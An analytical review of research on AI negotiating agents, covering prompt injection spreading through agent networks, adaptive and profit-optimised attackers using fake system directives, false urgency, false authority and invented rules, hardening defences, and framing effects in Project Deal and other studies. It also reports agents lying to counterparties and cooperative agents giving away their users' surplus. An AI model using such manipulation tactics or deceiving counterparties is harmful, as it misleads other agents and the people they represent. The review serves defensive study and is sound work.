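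Agents that resist injected commands in pairs may not resist them in a network. Huang and colleagues report that when Microsoft connected many agents, a single malicious message spread through more than 100 of them and circulated for over twelve minutes. Even GPT-5 struggled in that setting. An agent can cause harm by passing on an injected message without obeying it, because the next agent may trust the sender.

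### Fixed attacks and attackers who revise

Real counterparties can keep adjusting their tactics for as long as it is profitable, which neither the Microsoft study nor the MIT competition fully tested. Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft wrote their manipulative descriptions by hand and showed the same text to every model. If Sonnet 4.5 ignored a fake emergency, the restaurant didn't rewrite it and try again. The researchers say that their markets were static and that agents didn't learn from earlier results. Entrants in the MIT competition could test their prompts in advance against the same model their opponents would use and refine them after seeing their first-round results, but each agent then played the whole final with one fixed prompt.

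Suppose a model faces ten styles of attack. It blocks nine of them every time, but the tenth works 80% of the time.

- A test that uses only the nine blocked styles reports a success rate of 0%.
- A test that uses all ten equally often reports 8%.
- An attacker who tries each style, notices which one works and then keeps using it soon succeeds 80% of the time.

All three figures are for the same model. The first two reflect the tester's list of attacks as much as the model, while the third is closer to what a determined opponent would achieve. Training on known attacks can widen the gap between the first and third figures, because it lowers the first without necessarily changing the third.

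*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to suit the defence, get past published defences against both prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The attacker has an advantage because a developer has to release a defence before knowing what attacks it will face, and the attacker can then study it and respond.

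Training can still help, at least outside bargaining. Guo and colleagues' method made adaptive attacks by people on GPT-5-Mini much less successful, although an attacking model gradually got better at beating the defense as it kept training. A perfect score on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist adaptive ones.

Even without learning anything, an attacker gains from repetition. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

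1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

Workers who attacked Guo and colleagues' trained model succeeded on 0.4% of their attempts, compared with 1.5% for the original model. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 33% for the trained model and 78% for the original. A buyer's agent could make 100 attempts by sending one message to each of 100 sellers whose agents use the same model, then reuse any message that worked.

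### Making failed attempts cost something

In most injection tests, an attacker who fails loses only a little time. A negotiating agent can increase that loss by walking away from the deal. Suppose an honest buyer would get the bicycle for $70 and gain $10, while a successful injection would get it for the $60 floor and gain $20. Let *s* be the chance that the injection works.

If the agent ignores a failed attempt and keeps negotiating, the buyer still gains $10. The expected gain from trying is then 20*s* + 10(1 − *s*), or 10 + 10*s*, which is more than the gain from honesty for any *s* above zero. If the agent instead ends the talks after a failed attempt, the expected gain is 20*s*, which is more than the gain from honesty only when *s* is above 50%. A buyer who wants this particular bicycle should therefore stay honest if the agent ends talks after failed attempts and its model resists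 most injections.

This deterrent also costs the user, who loses $10 of surplus when the agent walks away from a $70 sale. The agent will sometimes mistake an innocent message for an attack, such as when a buyer pastes in a payment service's instructions or bluntly asks for the lowest price. The deterrent is also much weaker against a buyer who contacts 100 sellers and needs only one bicycle, because losing any single deal hardly matters to that buyer.

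A milder response is for the agent to keep bargaining but give no further weight to claims it can't check. The sale can still go through, but the attacker gets another try, and the next message may contain no command at all. Researchers have since built counterparties that use any wording that makes them a profit, and Huang and colleagues moved from hand-written attacks to thousands of strange sales stories in a simulated coffee-bean market.

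## What happens when a counterparty only changes the framing?

A counterparty can win a better deal without giving the agent any instructions. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, where they had copies of GPT-4 bargain with each other. They told one copy to fake desperation and beg, or to be cunning and insulting, and gave the other copy no such persona. Over 80 games per pairing, feigned desperation raised an agent's payoff by about 20%. Cunning was riskier. When the two sides had $100 to split, the cunning agent came out ahead in 82% of the games that had a winner, but some games ended without a deal, so it averaged only about $49, much like an agent with no persona.

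Bianchi and colleagues chose the personas themselves, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. A real counterparty could try many ways of presenting a deal and keep the ones that make money.

### A counterparty that keeps whatever pays

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, built a counterparty that does this. An attacking agent plays against a target agent, and both run on language models. The players can write whatever they like to each other for up to ten turns, but their offers and bids go through a fixed format, so a program can calculate each side's surplus. There are four games:

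- In *ultimatum bargaining*, the players split 100 points, and each has a private cost of 30. A player who receives 50 points therefore gains 20. If there is no deal, both get zero.
- In *bilateral trade*, the attacker wants to rent a computer chip for a day. The rental is worth $80 to the attacker and costs the target $40 to provide.
- In the *first-price auction*, two bidders each value an item at 30. Each submits one sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.
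- In the *provision-point game*, a project needs contributions totalling 100, and each player values it at 70. If the contributions fall short, the players get their money back.

The attacker runs on GPT-5.2 whatever the target is. A search program looks for the most profitable prompt to give it:

1. The program writes three variants of each prompt in its current pool.
2. Each variant plays several games against the target, which stays the same throughout.
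3. The program keeps the four variants with the highest average profit and starts again from those.

The search tries at most 60 prompts over five rounds. It scores them only on profit, so it doesn't check whether a message is honest or polite. In an earlier experiment, *EvoEmo* (2025) optimised sellers' emotional tactics for payoff, and the sellers came to use false urgency and false claims about the goods.

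Wang and colleagues then ran 20 new episodes with the attacker's original prompt and 20 with the winning one. The new episodes matter because luck usually raises the winning prompt's score a little in the games used to select it. But testing one winning prompt can't show how much the result would vary if the search were repeated.

### GPT-5.2 did worse than it seems

The table shows average surpluses in ultimatum bargaining, where an even split gives each side 20. The last column comes from a later test in which the target's prompt included extra rules.

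| Target | Attacker, before search | Attacker, after search | Target, after search | Target with extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

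Each side has a cost of 30, so any deal over the 100 points leaves a surplus of 40 to share. If an attacker gains more than 40, its target loses points. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 of the 100 points when its cost was 30, although it could have refused and lost nothing.

GPT-5.2 looks like the most resistant target, because the attacker gained least from it. But this average hides refusals. If a share *d* of the episodes end in a deal, the two sides' averages must add up to 40*d*, since a refusal gives both sides zero. For the other five models the averages add up to exactly 40, so those models never refused. For GPT-5.2,

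39.10 − 13.10 = 26.00 = 40*d*, so *d* = 0.65.

GPT-5.2 therefore agreed in 13 of the 20 episodes and refused in seven. Dividing its average loss by its agreement rate of 0.65 gives a loss of about 20 points per deal, so it typically accepted about 10 of the 100 points. The published confidence interval of 25.28 to 52.92 fits this reading, since 13 deals worth about 60 points to the attacker and seven refusals would give roughly 25 to 53.

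When GPT-5.2 did agree, it lost more than MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.6 or Kimi-K2. A user would have been better off with Kimi-K2, which never refused but lost only 2.40 points on average. A ranking by the attacker's profit would wrongly rate GPT-5.2 as better for the user than Kimi-K2.

A check that rejected any share below 30 would have prevented all these losses. It would have helped GPT-5.2 much less in bilateral trade, where the search raised the attacker's average gain from $17.85 to $36.75. The results varied so little that every episode must have ended in a deal, so the average price must have been $43.25. On average, GPT-5.2 covered its $40 cost but kept only $3.25 of the $40 surplus. GPT-OSS-120B did far worse and rented out the chip for about $20.

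The search also helped the attacker in the other two games. In the provision-point game, the attacker got GPT-OSS-120B to pay the project's full cost of 100, though the project was worth only 70 to it. In the auction, the attacker's average gain against GPT-5.2 rose from 7.62 to 16.80.

### Lies about the rules

Wang and colleagues grouped the attackers' messages by similarity and had a language model label the groups. Four types of tactic recur:

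| Tactic | What the attacker claims | What the target may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Another supplier's offer expires today | There is no time to bargain |
| Invented rules | The market flags any price outside a certain band | A fair price isn't allowed |
| False authority | The message comes from an auditor or test supervisor | The attacker's wishes are official |
| Redefined payoffs | The screen shows the two shares the wrong way round | A terrible offer is a generous one |

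All four leave the real payoffs unchanged, so they count as framing. Unlike a label such as "community swap", though, they work by giving the target false beliefs about the game. The target had the true rules in its own prompt, so it had no reason to accept an opponent's account of the scoring.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attackers didn't rely mainly on prompt injection. Most of the 21 groups support this, but at least nine include a fake system directive or an order to ignore earlier instructions. Four of those nine are among the six groups from ultimatum bargaining, so commands may explain more of the results in that game than the general conclusion suggests. The grouping doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show how much profit each tactic earned. Some groups also contain ordinary bargaining, such as a proposal to split the points evenly.

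The search could change the attacker's offers as well as its wording, so the rise in profit isn't a framing gap. An attacker might gain just by opening with a demand for 90 points instead of 60. But tough demands can't explain everything, because no demand makes it sensible to accept 10 points when the cost is 30. A target that did so had either come to believe something false or stopped comparing the offer with its cost.

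### Rules distilled from bad deals

The same episodes can help protect the target. Wang and colleagues took the ones in which the target had done worst and had the target's own model turn the mistakes in them into a short list of rules. They then added the list to the start of the target's prompt and ran the same attacker again. They call this *hardening*, and it involves no retraining.

With the rules, GPT-5.2's average surplus in ultimatum bargaining rose from −13.10 to 9.30, and the other five models also went from a loss to a gain. The rules helped because the models followed their own side's instructions, which is the kind of steerability a principal wants.

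The hardening rules stopped the models from accepting losses, but the models still got poor deals. Qwen3-32B's surplus after hardening was 5.00 in every episode, which means it accepted 35 of the 100 points each time and left the attacker with 35 of the 40 points of surplus. GPT-5.2's results varied a little, but not enough to allow more than two refusals in 20 episodes, so its typical deal must have given it about 10 points of surplus and the attacker about 30.

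The bigger limitation is that the main test used the attacker whose tricks the rules describe. A real counterparty could run the search again against the hardened agent. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that hardened agents did well against newly optimised attackers in most settings, but needed further rounds of attack and hardening in a minority of cases. Their main results don't include the numbers for these tests, so the jump to 9.30 is best read as evidence that an agent can learn to avoid a trick it has already seen.

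### The same tactics from a script

Urgency and false authority seem much less effective when nobody searches for the best version of each tactic. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models as negotiators for a simulated user in situations such as refund disputes and sales between individuals. A program sets the counterparty's prices, and templates supply its messages. Each situation appears once with a cooperative counterparty and once with each of six pressure tactics, four of which change only the wording.

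The benchmark counts a breach when the agent accepts a deal below the user's limit, acts without the approval it needs, or discloses private information. The four tactics changed the share of negotiations with a breach as follows:

| Change in the counterparty's wording | Change in breaches |
|---|---|
| Injected instruction | +16 points |
| Pretext for private information | +4 points |
| False urgency | +1 point |
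| False authority | 0 points |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. For three reasons, a developer would be wrong to conclude from this table alone that injections are the real danger and that framing hardly matters.

First, Liu's templates are fixed, whereas Wang and colleagues' attacker could discard a weak claim of authority and try another. Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B, which lost the most to the optimised attacker in ultimatum bargaining. Second, Liu's counterparty keeps improving its offers on the same schedule whatever it claims, whereas a real opponent might hold its price. In Liu's setup, an agent that ignores an "exploding" offer, or is just slow to reply, soon receives a better one.

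The third reason is that a count of breaches, like a price floor, misses poor deals within the user's limit. The tactic may therefore leave the user with a worse deal even where this table shows zero breaches.

### Coffee beans and strange stories

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft looked for variety instead of profit in work published in May 2026. They had a language model turn each of about 2,500 Wikipedia articles into roughly 12 negotiating strategies, about 30,000 in all. Many of the articles had nothing to do with trade. One strategy treats the goods as captives and the payment as a ransom; it is based on the general article about negotiation, which mentions hostage negotiators. Another borrows a concept from neural networks to explain why the buyer's payment software can't go above a certain price.

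A buyer then used these strategies in a simple market. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 benefits both sides. They have five turns to agree. If the seller sells all ten beans for $3 each, it gets $30 for beans it values at $40. The researchers counted any sale below $4 as a sign of vulnerability.

GPT-5 played the buyer against three sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of the negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5%, and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. When GPT-5 played itself 1,000 times without any special strategies, every deal benefited both sides. If the true loss rate there had also been 0.5%, the probability of no losses in 1,000 games would have been below 1%, so the strategies made a difference.

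It is less clear whether the strange strategies worked because they were strange. Huang and colleagues observed that models coped well with familiar tactics such as extreme opening prices and appeals to authority. The models held their price, made a counter-offer or identified the tactic in their reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training covers tricks that work on people, so models have no learned response to a story that most people would laugh at. This is plausible, but they only quantified the difference between strange strategies and no strategy. To separate the effect of strangeness from that of pushiness, they would need loss rates for equally aggressive buyers who used ordinary arguments.

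Their findings on authority also seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues', since fake auditors did well in those games. This may be because the optimised attackers found unusually good versions of a familiar trick. They also played different games against mostly different models.

The 0.5% loss rate is far below the 65% of ultimatum games in which GPT-5.2 accepted a loss, but much of the difference probably comes from averaging over thousands of negotiations with strategies that nobody had selected for success. A buyer who noted which strategies worked and reused them would presumably do better. The 0.5% also excludes poor deals that were still above cost.

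### A begging seller and an insulting one

Language models have improved a good deal since feigned desperation worked on GPT-4. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested buyers against sellers that begged, insulted them or refused almost every offer. They also used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as a buyer, rewarding it more for lower prices and penalizing it for going over its budget.

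The scores below are roughly the share of the available surplus that the buyer captured. Failed deals score zero, and deals or offers above the budget score negative.

| Seller | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Trained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.402 | 0.766 |
| Begging | 0.380 | 0.695 |
| Insulting | 0.126 | 0.499 |
| Unyielding | −0.001 | 0.117 |

The trained buyer bargained much better than GPT-5.4 and earned more from every seller, but these figures don't show that it was less sensitive to the seller's persona, although the paper describes it as more robust. Begging lowered the trained buyer's score by 0.071, about three times GPT-5.4's small drop of 0.022. The insulting seller lowered both buyers' scores by almost the same amount.

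The drop also cannot be attributed entirely to the sellers' tone, because the persona prompts changed how they bargained as well as how they talked. The unyielding seller was told to refuse nearly all offers, which would lower the score of even a buyer that ignored tone. The insulting seller may also have conceded less. Fixing the sellers' prices in advance, as Liu did in the benchmark of refunds and sales, would separate the effect of tone from the effect of bargaining.

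### The price of one sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, come closer to isolating the framing. They gave a shopping agent two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the agent recommended it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the sentence's monetary value to the seller.

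This method detects differences that a simple count of choices misses. When the prices were equal, agents chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six cues, but the cues' values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. On $100 headphones, the weakest of the six would let the seller charge $1.60 more and the strongest $21.40 more.

Some of these sentences might reasonably affect a buyer. Being a best-seller is some evidence of a product's quality, for example, although a seller has an obvious reason to make it up. One comparison avoids this problem by stating the same fact in two ways. One product's description said that nine out of ten buyers keep it, and the other's said that one out of ten returns it. The positive version still earned one of the largest premiums in the study.

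A seller can write that sentence without lying or giving an order, so neither fact-checking nor an instruction hierarchy would rule it out. The main caveats are that most of the models were fairly old, with GPT-4o as the reference, and that the agents made a single choice rather than bargaining. The study also gave them no instructions about how much the customer cared about price.

### Believing a lie without paying for it

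An agent that believes its counterparty too readily should lose money. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this by having two copies of the same model haggle over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. They negotiated for up to six rounds, and in each round both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

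In the experiment, both sides, only one side, or neither side knew the other's reservation price. A side that didn't know this price knew only the range it came from. Each of five models played 80 games in each condition, for a total of 320. GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral.

When only one side knew the other's limit, that side scored between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty. It rarely lied outright, but it often misled the other side or held back information. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose limit was $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed side scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, so it was slightly too trusting. When neither side knew the other's limit, most credulity scores were below 2.

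The uninformed side took most of the surplus in these games, although economic theory predicts that the informed side will. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an uninformed buyer got 70% of the surplus and an uninformed seller got 68%. The pattern held for all five models. The informed side tended to move towards a high or low opening price set by its uninformed opponent.

In this experiment, the uninformed agents accepted doubtful claims and still did well, while the informed agents told misleading stories and then gave way on price. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening prices largely determined the final deal in their car negotiations, and they likewise report that the informed side often made concessions and got little in return. A low opening price is an offer rather than a claim, so it may still sway an agent that has learned to doubt claims. Tests of resistance to framing should measure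 the financial outcome as well as the agent's apparent beliefs.

Training for profit didn't make agents much more sceptical. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3-8B as a buyer, as a seller, or as both. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and training the seller raised it by 35% to 47%, depending on the method. Honesty fell in both cases. With one method, the trained seller got an untrained buyer to pay, on average, more than the buyer's limit.

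The trained buyer's credulity rose slightly, by 0.11, in games where neither side knew the other's limit. In one example, an agent trained in both roles wrote messages as bland and polite as before training, and only its offers became more extreme. Rewarding profit can therefore make an agent negotiate harder without teaching it to judge what the other side says.

### Who supplied the label?

Many experiments report that a label or persona cue changes how a language model plays a game. Whether such a result applies to a negotiation depends on where the cue came from. If the cue was in the experimenter's prompt, it came from the same source as the description of the game and the model's goal, so a model that responds to it may be doing what its principal wants.

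*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that renaming the moves in a prisoner's dilemma changed how models played. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the moves were named Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated nearly 100% of the time, even when the experimenters changed the payoff values. When the moves were named Circle and Square, all four models in the study switched to a noisy mixture of both.

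The names didn't change the payoffs, so a player that cared only about its score should have ignored them. But the experimenters supplied the names, and a model might reasonably take the word "cooperate" as a hint about what they wanted. We can't tell from the result whether the model would respond the same way if its opponent introduced the word.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) offers the closest match to the bicycle buyer's "community swap". It retells a game in which players can contribute to a common pot or keep their money as a community project with members who invest. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 94% of its money in both versions, but the share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7% with the new story. The paper concludes that the story didn't significantly alter the models' core behaviour, which seems to understate a drop of nearly 24 percentage points. Here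 too the story was part of the official rules, so an agent that became more generous may have understood its instructions correctly.

Cues about the other player's identity raise the same problem. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) told models either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similarly the other player makes decisions, and cooperation emerged in its games as the score rose. It makes sense to respond to an accurate score, because two players who are almost certain to make the same choice will probably either both cooperate or both defect, and each does better if both cooperate. A counterparty's claim that "we run on the same model" is much weaker grounds for trust, because an agent that planned to exploit the other player would say the same.

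De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cues from both sources in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. They had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. The experimenters told each model whether its opponent had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none, and said that the reputation came from a questionnaire. The opponent supplied two other cues through its moves and a picture of its face after each round. A cooperative face showed joy when both sides cooperated and regret when the opponent exploited the model, while a competitive face showed the opposite.

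Among the older models in the study (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), the opponent's moves generally had the most influence and its face the least. Influence here is the share of variation a cue explained after setting aside the other cues. For GPT-4o, it was 0.660 for reputation and 0.030 for the face. The face had more influence on Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.114. Newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, relied more on moves and reputation and less on the face.

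A model that trusts its instructions would respond strongly to the reputation, as GPT-4o did, so this result is weak evidence about whether an opponent could talk it into cooperating. The response to the faces is more relevant because the faces came from the counterparty. They were uninformative by design, since each expression appeared equally often with a generous strategy and an exploitative one. A model couldn't know this at the start, so it was reasonable to give a smile some weight in the first round. After several rounds, the opponent's moves were much better evidence than its expression.

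To learn how an agent would handle the "community swap", an experimenter would have to measure the framing gap with that label in the buyer's message rather than in the instructions. A third version with the label in the user's instructions would show whether the agent can respond to the label when its user uses it and ignore it when only the buyer does.

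## Can the agent's own side still steer it, and what does resistance cost?

The user selling the bicycle asked for a friendly tone and at least $60. Tone is part of the agent's *manner*, along with its persona and language, while price is part of its *results*, meaning which deals it makes and on what terms. Manner should be easier to steer, because the agent writes all of its own messages. Results also depend on the other side, since an agent told to get $78 can ask for it but still needs a buyer who agrees to pay that much.

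An agent can also follow its user's instruction to bargain hard without getting a better result. It might open at $95 instead of $80 and concede more slowly, but still sell for $70.

### A cowboy and some hard bargainers

Anthropic tested both kinds of steering in Project Deal, which it ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026. The 69 participants worked in its San Francisco office, and each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Their answers went into the agents' system prompts.

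Four copies of the market ran in parallel with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged goods according to its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. The four markets produced 782 deals in total.

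The agents followed requests about style very well. One participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent mentioned drought and dust storms when advertising a toy dog. The agents also followed some specific requests about results. One that had permission to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3.

Asking the agent to be tough had much less visible effect. Some participants wanted a hard bargainer, including one who told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews to identify these people, and the researchers compared their results with everyone else's. The table shows those estimates alongside the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.

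| Outcome | Aggressive instructions | Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | +5.2 points (*p* = 0.43) | +6.6 points (*p* = 0.057) |
| Price received as seller | +$0.95 (*p* = 0.275) | +$2.68 (*p* = 0.030) |
| Price paid as buyer | +$0.56 (*p* = 0.778) | −$2.45 (*p* = 0.015) |

The $0.95 takes asking prices into account. Without that adjustment, aggressive sellers got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. They may have owned better things, or a high asking price may itself be a good way to steer an agent, and the adjustment removes both effects. (The size of the $0.95 is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic describes the underlying measure as a fraction of the gap between asking price and minimum price, not as an amount in dollars.)

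Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. That matches what the experiment detected, but the estimates for aggressive instructions are imprecise. The *p*-value for the buyer estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$3.30 to +$4.40. This includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus, so hard bargaining might have been worth just as much. Participants also chose their own instructions, whereas a lottery assigned the models. Anthropic notes some tension with 2025 work by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompted their agents affected performance.

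The agents may well have obeyed the aggressive instructions. Sales and prices don't show whether an agent ignored the order to lowball or lowballed and then settled at the usual price. Anthropic doubts that poor instruction-following was the cause, because the cowboy agent stayed in character so faithfully.

The market was also friendly. The traders' principals were colleagues spending their employer's money, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Project Deal therefore shows that users can steer an agent's manner when nobody is trying hard to interfere, but not whether they keep that control against a counterparty that has searched for the most profitable thing to say.

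One sale shows how one user's instructions about manner become framing for someone else's agent. A buyer's agent, playing a cowboy on its user's instructions, was offered a broken folding bicycle for $75. It pleaded poverty, mentioned the tyres and the latch, and offered $55. The seller's agent, running on Opus, settled at $65. In another of the markets, Haiku represented the same seller and sold the same buyer the same bicycle for $38. Only the latch was a good reason to lower the price, but one item isn't enough to tell how much of either discount came from the latch and how much from the hardship story.

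The participants hardly noticed which model they had. They rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale centred on 4, and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results from Haiku. If users can't tell that a weak agent is costing them money, they probably can't tell when a buyer's framing is either, so a developer shouldn't rely on complaints to reveal the problem.

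### The book trade

Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gave the researchers more control. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, so the researchers could score how well each agent served its user. After the agents had traded, the researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

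The model again made more difference than the instructions. But this time, agents told to be ruthless seemed to do slightly better, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, which summarised a Financial Times report.

| | Project Deal | Project Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the instructions? | The participants | The researchers, in the re-runs |
| How often did the market run? | Four times | Dozens of times per trading floor |
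| What counted as a good result? | More sales and better prices | A book the user ranked highly |
| Did tough instructions help? | No significant effect | Reportedly a slight advantage |

The two results are compatible. Project Deal could easily have missed a small effect, and Project Swap had a better chance of finding one because it could vary the instructions while keeping the participants and books the same. The evidence therefore favours a small benefit from toughness over none. However, the size of the benefit in Project Swap matters, and a second-hand report that it was "slight" doesn't give a figure.

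According to 凤凰网, some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users had ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home. Whether this was good conduct depends on who wanted it, which an observer couldn't tell from the trades alone. Anthropic said its goal for the event was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy, so an agent with this goal in its instructions was being steered successfully. An agent whose user had asked only for the best available book gave that user's surplus to people it didn't represent.

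Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what the agents didn't know about their users. When an agent ranked ten books after the five-minute chat, its ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. An agent that knows so little about its user's taste has few grounds for rejecting another agent's sales pitch. More information from the user would probably make the agent easier to steer and harder to mislead.

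### Limits, lies and plans

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared more models in harder negotiations. They used cases from a business-school course, such as a job offer with several terms to settle, and collected over 25,000 transcripts from language-model agents. They began with 326 models. In one screening test, the two sides' limits left no possible deal, and models passed only if they reliably walked away. After further screening and the addition of some newer models, the final set had 13.

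Even among these 13, compliance with instructions varied from model to model, and rankings based on deals alone did not show this. Honesty also varied. Some xAI models had lie rates in the single digits or low teens, compared with about 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. A user who wants a good price without deception could easily pick the wrong model by looking only at which ones win.

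Zhu and colleagues also found a way to steer results that worked better than asking for toughness in Project Deal. In "pro" mode, the agent tracks what the other side seems to want and plans its goals and tactics for each round. When Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated with itself over a job, this raised its normalised joint-surplus score from 0.800 to 0.903. Pairs of business students averaged 0.874. GPT-5, which had little room to improve, rose only from 0.960 to 0.970. Joint surplus doesn't measure each side's share, so these figures can't show that planning protects a principal. They do suggest that giving a model a bargaining procedure can help it more than asking it to adopt a certain attitude.

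### More suspicious or better at judging?

A developer worried about manipulation might tell the agent to distrust the other side, but this could cost the user money. The agent might disbelieve a buyer who correctly says that a bicycle's brakes are worn, and hold out for $78. It might mistake an honest deadline for a pressure tactic and lose a $72 sale. It might even dismiss a late change from its own user as a trick.

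Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, helps to separate suspicion from good judgement. Suppose an agent has to accept or reject claims made by buyers. Let *H* be the share of false claims it rejects and *F* the share of true claims it rejects. Two numbers then describe the agent:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first number, *d*′, is called *discriminability* and measures how well the agent tells false claims from true ones. The second, *c*, is the *criterion*, or response bias, and measures how much it takes to make the agent reject a claim. A lower *c* means a more suspicious agent. Here are three invented agents:

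| Agent | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Perceptive | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

The suspicious and perceptive agents would score the same on a test that used only false claims. But the suspicious agent also rejects 31% of true claims, more than four times as many as the perceptive one. It rejects claims more readily than the ordinary agent but is no better at telling true ones from false ones.

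The suspicious agent makes fewer mistakes than the ordinary agent only when more than about 62% of buyers' claims are false. When half are false, the suspicious agent makes 19 mistakes per 100 claims and the ordinary agent makes 16. The threshold is lower if wrongly believing a claim does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. Lie rates vary widely in PieArena, which suggests that no single level of suspicion suits every opponent. The perceptive agent does better than the ordinary one whatever the opponent is like.

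### What safety prompts change

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used this method to study refusals of harmful requests. Refusing an unsafe request corresponds to rejecting a false claim, and refusing a safe request to rejecting a true one. The study gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts from eight families. Each family had a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification or treating quoted text as untrusted. Each also included vague prompts, explicit prompts, and explicit prompts with a fallback rule for uncertain cases.

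For each number, the table shows how much of the variation each factor explained after setting aside the other factors, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Factor | Discriminability (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 91% | 94% |
| Prompt family | 8% | 29% |
| Clarity of the prompt | 1% | 19% |

Clearer prompts changed the criterion by more than chance would explain, but their effect on discriminability was small enough to be chance. As the prompts went from vague to explicit with a fallback rule, average *c* fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while average *d*′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with exactly those averages would go from refusing 75% of unsafe requests to refusing 80%, and from refusing 4.6% of safe requests to refusing 5.8%. A developer who looked only at the unsafe requests would mistake this greater tendency to refuse for a better ability to tell safe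 requests from unsafe ones.

All 13 models refused more readily under the prompts about refusing than under those about answering. Differences in discriminability between prompt families were smaller, and their direction varied by model. As in Anthropic's markets, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

The prompts about untrusted text are the most relevant to a negotiation. They raised the share of responses classified as isolating the source from 0.23% to only 0.96%. This figure is weak evidence about whether the prompts worked, because the classifier saw only the model's response. If a model ignored a command inside a quotation without saying so and carried on with the task, it could look as though it was simply complying with the user.

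### From refusals to bargaining

Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their findings extend to agents, and bargaining differs from their test in that the principal can supply relevant facts. A safety prompt such as "prioritise safety" makes the model more cautious but gives it little information about which requests are dangerous. Similarly, telling a negotiating agent to "be suspicious of buyers" would probably just lower the criterion, whereas telling it that "similar bicycles sell for about $75, and only I can change the floor" gives it something to check the buyer's claims against and could well raise discriminability.

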